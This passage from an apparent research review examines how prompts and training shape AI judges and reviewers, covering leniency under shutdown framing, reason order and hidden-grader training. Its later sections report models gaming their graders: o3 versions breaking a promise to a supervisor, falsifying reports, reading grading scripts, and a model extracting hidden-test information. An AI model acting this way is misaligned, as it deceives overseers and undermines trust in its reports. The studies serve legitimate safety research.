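Better evidence comes from tasks with right answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. Some prompts added a sentence about the models that had written the responses, saying either that low scores would lead to their retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to their use by millions of people.

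All three sentences made the judges slightly more lenient. On two sets of safety questions, the share of responses they called unsafe fell by about three percentage points on average. Even the sentence about millions of users had this effect, although it should have been a reason for caution.

On HarmBench, one of the sets, the retraining sentence made Qwen2.5 object less readily, but Qwen2.5 remained just as good at telling subtly harmful responses from sound ones. The share of subtly harmful responses it objected to fell from 38.7% to 32.7%, and the share of sound ones fell from 10.0% to 7.3%. Its d-prime, which measures how well it told the two apart, works out to 0.99 without the sentence and 1.01 with it.

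The leniency is much clearer on the HarmBench set than on the WildGuard set. Across the three judges, three sentences and four kinds of response, objections fell in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench and rose in three. On WildGuard they fell in 16 and rose in 13. Gupta and colleagues also did not test a prompt with a harmless extra sentence, so some of the effect could come from adding any sentence marked as important. The consequences were for the model under review, whereas an accountable reviewer expects to face them personally.

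In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open-weight models check 929 correct and 929 flawed step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Some versions of the prompt included an extra sentence saying that either the model itself or another model would later have to correct the solution.

These sentences didn't make the two Qwen models better at telling errors from non-errors. Their d-prime changed reliably in 13 comparisons and fell in all of them. The third model, Ministral, had one reliable rise. Avoiding the work of making corrections doesn't seem to explain the results. One of the Qwen models had a false-alarm rate about three percentage points higher when it had to make a correction only if it reported an error than when it had to make one regardless.

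Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tried telling the models, in one sentence, that subtle errors were very rare in such solutions and that reviewers faced far more criticism for false alarms than for missed errors. This lowered the false-alarm rate by 14 points in Ministral and by 4 in one Qwen model, with no reliable change in the other Qwen model. The sentence in effect describes a known audience, because the reviewer learns from it which mistake people mind more, but it also gives a reason to expect fewer errors.

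In the other Qwen model, simply restating the task raised the false-alarm rate by nearly seven points. Announcing an examiner could therefore change a model's verdicts for reasons unrelated to the examiner. Some models may not respond to the framing at all. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models from their main analysis because the models' false-alarm rates hardly changed with the framing.

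*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that an examiner without a stated opinion may have little effect. The study added notes to the material given to an AI judge checking another AI agent's work. Notes that confidently asserted something about the work changed many verdicts, especially if they came from an expert. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of the same length. However, the source was someone who might know about the work, not someone the judge expected to answer to. A prompt such as "you will have to justify this" also gives the model something to prepare for.

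The study found that judges were easier to push towards severity than leniency. On four of five datasets, false notes that the work had failed turned more correct verdicts into incorrect ones than false notes that it had succeeded. If a prompt makes the examiner sound stern, the most likely result may be more objections to good work.

### Having to explain, with nobody listening

A prompt can require a justification without mentioning anyone who will read it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. Each task had one correct program and one with a bug. Some prompts asked only for a yes or no, some asked for an explanation after the answer, and some also asked for a corrected program if the answer was no.

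The table covers MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks. The d-prime values are calculated from Jin and Chen's error rates.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | d′: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 2.15 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
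| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 1.14 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

The table gives no d-prime for GPT-4o on the longer prompts because the model missed almost no bugs, which makes the figure too unstable to be useful. It missed so few because it rejected most programs, including most of the correct ones. Asking for an explanation also made Llama much more likely to reject programs, while Mistral became less likely to and Gemini and Claude barely changed. The table shows no large gain in d-prime, and asking for a fix reduced it in both open-weight models.

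GPT-4o and Llama gave their explanations after their verdicts, so they must have responded to the request itself. This resembles the effect of expecting to justify oneself, but it could also come from training. People who ask for an explanation and a fix usually think something is wrong, so a model trained on their requests may have learned to find a fault in response. Whatever the cause, a firm that compared a prompt saying "an examiner will want your reasons" with one asking only for a verdict might attribute to the examiner an effect of the request for reasons.

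Most of these models are now old, and reviewing code without running it is unusually error-prone. Newer models may reject fewer correct programs.

### Reasons before the verdict or after it

In the 1989 experiment, an unknown audience made students' thoughts more complex if they wrote their thoughts down before rating the policies, and less complex if they rated the policies first. A prompt can make a model give its reasons before or after its verdict, but only reasons given first can affect the verdict.

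Asking for reasons first often but not always helps AI reviewers. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) compared a model's grades for teachers' questions with human grades. When the model had to analyse each question before grading it, agreement on how deep the questions were rose from 70.5% to 87.0%. Agreement on how open-ended they were rose only from 55.7% to 63.0%. A clearer marking guide alone raised it to 83.3%. With the clearer guide, analysing first raised agreement on openness to 94.5% but did not improve agreement on depth. The analysis also followed set steps, so the gains don't come purely from putting the analysis before the grade.

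*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges did worse on easy comparisons when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models did much worse without one, while a few of the best models did as well or slightly better. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), however, reports that scores were closer to human ones when the model gave them before its explanation.

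*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) found that models checked facts about equally well whether they gave their verdict or their justification first. The test used 500 real claims with evidence for or against them. Llama 3.1 was right 69.7% of the time when it gave its verdict first and 72.5% when it gave its justification first. For Qwen3, the figures were 89.5% and 88.0%. Differences this small could be due to chance in a test of this size. Qwen3 also had its reasoning mode on, so it had already reasoned about the claim before it wrote either part of its answer.

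This kind of reasoning probably matters more than the order of the final answer. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri turned it on for their two Qwen models, false alarms fell from 18.5% to 6.3% and from 23.2% to 5.9%. They also allowed longer answers, which may explain part of the drop, but the improvement came without an audience and was far larger than any they got from adding sentences about future duties.

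A verdict demanded too early can mean very little. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two texts. On some pairs, a judge didn't naturally start with its choice. When the researchers forced it to choose at that point, swapping the order of the texts flipped its choice 90% of the time, so it was mostly picking by position. When they let it finish writing first, its choice flipped 47.5% of the time.

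#### Whether models decide before they write

Putting the reasons first is less useful if the model has in effect already chosen. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer at once. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and the model kept reasoning for an average of 760 tokens (words or pieces of words) after its last change.

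Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool. They could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity, sometimes before the model had written a word. When they altered this activity to reverse the decision, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found similar early signs of yes-or-no answers.

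Results differ on other tasks. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small models partway through school mathematics problems and found that they worked towards the answer step by step. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), models given puzzles with several solutions settled on one gradually over much of their reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no sign of the final answer before the reasoning began.

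The difference may depend on whether a model can answer without intermediate steps. It can often guess whether a claim is true this way, but it can't do a long sum. Reviewing involves both kinds of task. A model may form an instant impression of an essay, but it may find a bug in a program only by tracing what the program does. Prompts that ask for reasons first should help more with finding the bug than with judging the essay.

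Devasier also tested something close to defensive bolstering, using LLaDA, a model that can fill in the words of an answer in any order. He held a wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA write the justification. In 56% of cases the justification supported the wrong verdict, through bad logic, invented facts or other failures, and in the other 44% it contradicted the verdict. Most AI reviewers write from left to right and may behave differently.

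The 1989 experiment tested the order of reasons and verdict together with the presence of an audience, but none of these experiments did. So they don't show whether telling a model to expect an examiner helps when it gives its reasons first, or makes it more one-sided when it has already given its verdict.

### Separating the audience from the instruction

The prompt "An examiner will question you, so consider the objections to your verdict" both announces an audience and tells the model to consider objections. If the reviews improve, the instruction alone may be the cause. *Verdict* (2025), a software library for building AI judges, has a set-up that works without an audience. GPT-4o argues for and against each of two answers, then another copy of GPT-4o reads the arguments and chooses an answer.

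A fair test needs at least four prompts, all sent with the same pieces of work:

- **Filler:** asks for a verdict and adds a harmless sentence of about the same length as the others.
- **Examiner only:** says that an examiner, whose views the model doesn't know, will ask it to justify its verdict.
- **Objections only:** asks for the strongest objections to the likely verdict before the verdict itself, and mentions no audience.
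- **Examiner and objections:** combines the two, with the request for objections worded identically.

To measure what the audience adds, the firm can compare the prompt that has both the examiner and the instruction to raise objections with the prompt that has only the instruction. If the results are the same, the firm can leave the examiner out. Even then, the examiner-only prompt may do better than the filler, because mentioning an examiner may lead the model to raise objections unasked. In that case, the examiner is a less direct way of giving the instruction.

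The test could include two more prompts, one in which the examiner thinks well of the work and one in which the examiner thinks badly of it. Without them, the test can show whether having an audience is better than having none, but not whether an audience with unknown views is better than one with known views. Running every prompt twice, once with the reasons first and once with the verdict first, would reproduce the two orders of the 1989 experiment.

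Researchers should also use several wordings of each prompt. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's answers and sometimes made them worse, and that the effect was hard to predict. The tone may also hint at what the examiner wants. *RAudit* (2026) challenged answers that models had already given, and polite challenges produced 2.75 times as much sycophancy as blunt ones. Mazaheri and Mazaheri used five wordings throughout and warn that none of their comparisons can be safely judged from a single wording.

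### A worked example

Suppose researchers give an AI reviewer 100 flawed and 100 sound pieces of work. The figures below are invented. With no audience, the reviewer objects to 60 of the flawed pieces and 10 of the sound ones:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.2533 + 1.2816 ≈ 1.53

The researchers then announce an examiner whose views the reviewer doesn't know. The table shows two possible results.

| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
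|---|---|---|---|
| No audience | 60 | 10 | 1.53 |
| Unknown audience, more objection | 75 | 25 | 1.35 |
| Unknown audience, real gain | 75 | 10 | 1.96 |

With 75 hits and 25 false alarms, the reviewer catches more flaws but has become less discerning, because a reviewer that kept its original d-prime of 1.53 and objected more readily would reach 75 hits with about 19 false alarms. The firm would do better to ask for a stricter review, if the model could comply without losing discernment. With 75 hits and 10 false alarms, the reviewer has become more discerning. But if the objections-only prompt also gives 75 and 10, the improvement comes from asking for objections.

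The difference matters more when flaws are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces are flawed. With no audience, the reviewer makes 60 correct objections and 90 false ones, so 40% of its objections are right. If it objects to 75% of flawed pieces and 25% of sound ones, it makes 75 correct objections and 225 false ones, so only 25% are right. People who have to follow up every objection may soon stop taking them seriously. If it objects to 75% of flawed pieces and 10% of sound ones, about 45% of its objections are right.

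A hundred flawed and a hundred sound pieces would be too few for a real test, because even the rise from 1.53 to 1.96 could easily be due to chance. If each prompt had its own pieces, researchers would need about 400 of each kind per prompt for a four-in-five chance of detecting that rise, and nearly 1,900 of each to detect the fall to 1.35. Using the same pieces for every prompt should reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between the pieces would largely cancel out.

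## Whether training can stand in for an unknown audience

Training can make a model's score depend on an examiner, while a prompt can only describe one. A single grader with fixed tastes is in effect a known audience, so one proposal is to use many graders with different tastes, pick one at random for each review, and never tell the model which one it has. The model then can't benefit from matching any one grader's tastes.

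Training would aim to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ R_g(x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a piece of work, y for the model's review of it, and R_g(x, y) for the score that grader g gives the review. E is the average over pieces of work, reviews the model might write, and graders drawn at random from the pool.

### Two graders and a flawed piece of work

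Suppose, using invented figures, that the work is flawed and the pool contains two graders. The lenient one gives 1 point for an approval and none for a rejection, and the strict one does the reverse. Both also look for mistakes, and a wrong approval loses an expected 0.3 points with either of them, perhaps because each notices the flaw 30% of the time and then deducts a point. A vague verdict, such as "promising but uneven", earns 0.6 points from both.

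| Verdict on flawed work | Grader known to be lenient | Grader known to be strict | Even chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reject | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vague | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model that knows it has the lenient grader does best by approving the flawed work. If it doesn't know which grader it has, rejection earns 0.5 and approval only 0.2. Hiding the graders' tastes removes the incentive to conform, but the incentive to be accurate comes from the graders' ability to catch errors. Without the resulting 0.3 penalty, both verdicts would earn 0.5 and the model would have no reason to choose the right one.

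The pool doesn't have to be evenly balanced. If a share p of the graders is lenient and a wrong approval costs c, approval earns p − c and rejection earns 1 − p, so rejection is better when:

p < (1 + c) / 2

With a cost of 0.3, rejection earns more than approval when fewer than 65% of the graders are lenient. If the cost rises to 1, approval never earns more than rejection, even from a grader the model knows to be lenient. So hiding graders' tastes from the model is most useful when graders miss many errors.

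The vague verdict is a bigger problem, since it scores higher than either firm verdict when the grader is hidden. Like Simonson's middle option, it is one that no evaluator can hate. Scoring each review by its lowest score from any grader, a natural precaution against flattery, would make vagueness even more attractive. Approval would then score −0.3, rejection 0, and the vague verdict 0.6. In this example, a developer who averages the scores instead has to penalize vagueness by more than 0.1.

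However, a reviewer is sometimes unsure, and some of the work it sees is sound. Let q be the probability the reviewer assigns to a piece being flawed. If graders penalise only wrong approvals, approval scores 0.5 − 0.3q on average and rejection scores 0.5, so the best policy is to reject anything that raises the slightest doubt. Graders therefore need to penalise wrong rejections too. If those also lose 0.3, the reviewer should approve when q is below a half and reject when it is above. Lowering the score for a vague verdict to 0.4 then makes vagueness the best choice only when q is between a third and two-thirds, which is roughly when a reader would want the reviewer to admit that it can't tell.

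### Learning the average grader

Auditors can learn a manager's views from a few returned files, and a model in training receives far more feedback than that. Over many episodes it can learn what graders reward on average. If a grader's chance of selection doesn't depend on the work, the objective contains nothing else:

average score = Σ p(g) × R_g(x, y)

In this formula, p(g) is the probability of drawing grader g. The same reviews would be optimal if a single grader gave each one the graders' average score. So the model ends up with a known audience, unlike Tetlock's students, who expected to meet a stranger once.

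How much this matters depends on which tastes remain after averaging. In the example, the opposed tastes cancel. The average grader gives 0.5 for any firm verdict and deducts points for mistakes, so the model best pleases this grader by being right. But tastes that graders share remain. If the lenient and the strict grader both give an extra 0.2 for long reviews, so does the average grader, and the model will learn to write long reviews. Shared tastes seem especially likely if the graders are language models, since developers train many of these on similar text.

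*Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical study of agents shaped by experience and selection, similarly warns that agents who learn to match how often people reward each action are aligned only if people reward appropriate conduct.

Training can also spread traits that no grader likes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to explain how. In simplified form:

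change in a trait's average ∝ covariance of the trait with reward

In a simplified experiment, reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, but the researchers added a separate trait that tended to accompany high quality. The trait became more common during training, and it became rarer when they paired it with poor quality instead. Similarly, if a reviewer's most accurate reports happen to be its sternest, training that rewards accuracy may make it sterner in general.

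Drawing graders from a pool also hides the grader only if nothing in the work reveals who it is. Suppose lenient graders handle 70% of student essays. For a model that recognises a student essay, the expected reward is then 0.4 for approving a flawed one and 0.3 for rejecting it. Models may well learn to use such clues. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models on four "vulnerability games", including one on context-dependent compliance. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

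### Critics and verified answers

Accuracy depends on the graders catching errors, so one way a developer could improve it is to train the reviewer against a critic, a second model that looks for mistakes in the reviewer's verdicts. In the example, if a critic raised the chance of catching a wrong approval from 30% to 60%, the reviewer would do better by rejecting as long as fewer than 80% of the graders were lenient.

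But the critic needs a reward too. If it is rewarded for convincing the same graders, it will learn to raise the objections they like, and the pressure to conform will return. A developer can avoid this by rewarding the critic only for objections that a later check confirms, though the accuracy then comes from the check.

The other method is to reward the reviewer according to answers that someone verifies later, for example by running the program or by planting known flaws in the work. This is outcome accountability for a model. The reviewer could state a probability r that the work is flawed and receive a reward based on the Brier score from the forecasting tournament:

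reward = 1 − (r − y)²

Here y is 1 if the work turns out to be flawed and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer that is 90% sure of a flaw can expect a reward of 0.91 if it reports 90%, but only 0.75 if it reports 50%. Vagueness therefore lowers the expected reward even if nobody notices it in the text, and no grader's taste affects the score. A cruder reward that depended only on whether the verdict was right would give a reviewer that is 51% sure no reason to sound less certain than one that is 99% sure.

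Some evidence suggests that rewards of this kind reduce hedging. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), researchers trained small models on 9 million puzzle games played by an ideal Bayesian player, so that they could calculate the best decision exactly. The models hedged at first, but after reinforcement learning on the outcomes of games, they switched away from a familiar action more often when switching helped and less often when it didn't. Reinforcement learning, however, worked only if the model already tried the right action some of the time, just as a reviewer can't be rewarded for finding a fake citation if it never looks citations up.

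The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly training pushes a behaviour in each batch of examples:

push = learning constant × how often the behaviour occurs × its average advantage in reward

Suppose a reviewer raises objections to its own view in 2% of its reviews and is vague in 40%. If both habits have the same advantage, training at first reinforces vagueness 20 times as strongly. It may therefore help to teach the careful habit by example before reinforcement learning begins. The Beam developers also used their predictions to change the reward and suppress unwanted habits, including needless formatting, and a developer might penalize vagueness in the same way.

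Verified answers are only as good as the check, though, and many kinds of work, such as essays, have no check. Even where a test exists, it may be weak. In the programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests. The paper reported that training on human feedback makes models better at persuading people of wrong answers. A later examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found problems with the paper's set-up and could not replicate the result in the one setting it tried. So it's less clear than it once seemed that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead.

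### When a model works for its grader

Even if a developer gets all of this right and the trained reviewer scores well, the reviewer may have learned the wrong thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards accuracy, a reward-seeking reviewer will write the same reviews as one that is trying to be accurate.

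To tell the two apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of imitation articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Comparing how the copies behave shows whose preference the model follows.

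The experiment needed to contrast two authorities. In early trials with only one, models that learned what EU law favored sometimes inferred that OpenAI's leadership had the same preferences. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may treat such a prompt as a test. Any experiment that tells a model about an examiner has the same problem.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool and then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

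| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In each case, the documents described leadership and the grader as having opposite preferences. The late version therefore broke its promise most when it believed leadership wanted honesty. A second task, which tempted it to falsify reports, gave a similar result. The 87% rate is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it had read any documents, so the effect of the documents was to make a model that usually broke its promise honest when it thought honesty would score well.

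Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in choices of coding style where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't merely become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

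To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of the four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

Hidden graders may not prevent reward-seeking. When a model learns the wrong goal, developers usually add training cases where pursuing that goal leads to a bad score. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward gets a high score in every case.

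Models may also try to find out how they will be graded, like an auditor reading the partner's private notes. Some versions of o3 searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of attempts on tests aimed at reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

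Results from other models are more reassuring. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR). This was a course project, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

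Models in the same family do seem to notice evaluation more as training goes on. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a larger version mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Noticing an audience may therefore be separate from working for it.

The model family probably matters too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the cheating that models had learned on some coding problems spread to others much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family than in the Qwen 3 family.

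### Why variety could make this worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many situations, such as seeking reward. The hidden-grader proposal relies on variety, so it may encourage reward seeking.

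*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when training should favour reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes it more likely. That would be a problem for the hidden-grader proposal, which relies on variety. To see how this could happen, suppose that 100 training steps on tasks where an approach earns reward double how often the model uses it. At the start, the habit of pleasing one particular grader is 10,000 times as common as the general approach of working out what the current grader wants.

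After 2,000 steps with that grader alone, both approaches have doubled 20 times, and the habit is still 10,000 times as common as the general approach. If 20 graders with different tastes split the 2,000 steps equally instead, training rewards the habit for only 100 steps. The habit then doubles once, while the general approach still doubles 20 times and becomes about 52 times as common as the habit.

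The arithmetic assumes that what the model learns with one grader carries over completely to the others. A reply to *Physics of RL* points out that the argument depends on this transfer. With little transfer, the general approach grows more slowly and variety favours it less.

Varying the graders should favour both working out what the grader wants and checking the work carefully, since careful checking earns reward from every grader who catches errors. Which approach spreads faster depends on how common each is at the start and how much extra reward it brings. If the model can't tell which grader it has, thinking about graders helps it only with the preferences they share. The proposal therefore looks most promising if the graders share few preferences, leave no clues about which of them is grading, and catch many errors.

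Even so, a high score wouldn't show why the reviewer was careful. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise.

Developers can also directly reward the qualities they want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios targeting traits such as truthfulness. The traits improved in subject areas left out of training, but two other models showed much weaker results. This is encouraging for at least one model, though testing a model on new subjects is different from testing it with a new grader. A model could be truthful about both medicine and law and still have learned what one kind of grader likes.

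### Training the reasons a reviewer gives

Training changes the reasons a model gives as well as its choices. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to imitate everyday rules about fairness and cheating from a dataset based largely on Reddit posts. One version of each model learned the rules as written, and another learned opposite rules, generated by GPT-5 mini, that mostly appealed to self-interest. The models then chose whether to reveal or keep a secret in 100 dilemmas and explained their choices.

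Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the explanations without knowing which version each came from. Of the original LLaMA model's explanations, 40% cited safety rules or professional limits and another 40% cited moral principles. Of the explanations from the version retrained on the opposite rules, 85% cited self-interest. In one dilemma about favouritism, the original model's answer revealed that executives had interfered and gave transparency as the reason. The retrained model's answer was that the investigation had found no problems, and it cited confidentiality and the risk to the company's reputation.

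A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, could reverse these effects. With a prompt to value honesty and fairness, every sampled explanation from all three versions of LLaMA appealed to moral principles. With a prompt to value the opposite, the original LLaMA cited self-interest 85% of the time, just as the retrained version had without such a prompt. Each percentage comes from only about 20 explanations, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Qwen changed less under training and still gave mostly moral reasons after learning the opposite rules. Many of Pixtral's explanations made no sense.

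A model that gave clear reasons did not necessarily make good choices. On a separate set of 1,819 test cases, 63% of the retrained LLaMA's answers were wrong but consistent with its stated rule, compared with 8% of the original's. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an explicit, consistent defence of a harmful choice is harder to challenge than a muddled one.

The dilemmas are an uncertain test of misconduct, because the study's design treats keeping the secret as the safe choice while its discussion of the results treats concealment as the fault. So the study gives better evidence that training and prompts change a model's reasons than that they made its choices worse. The models also learned from examples rather than from a grader, and reinforcement learning might leave habits that a prompt can't override as easily. If it doesn't, one line in a client's prompt could undo much of what a reviewer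 had learned from hidden graders.
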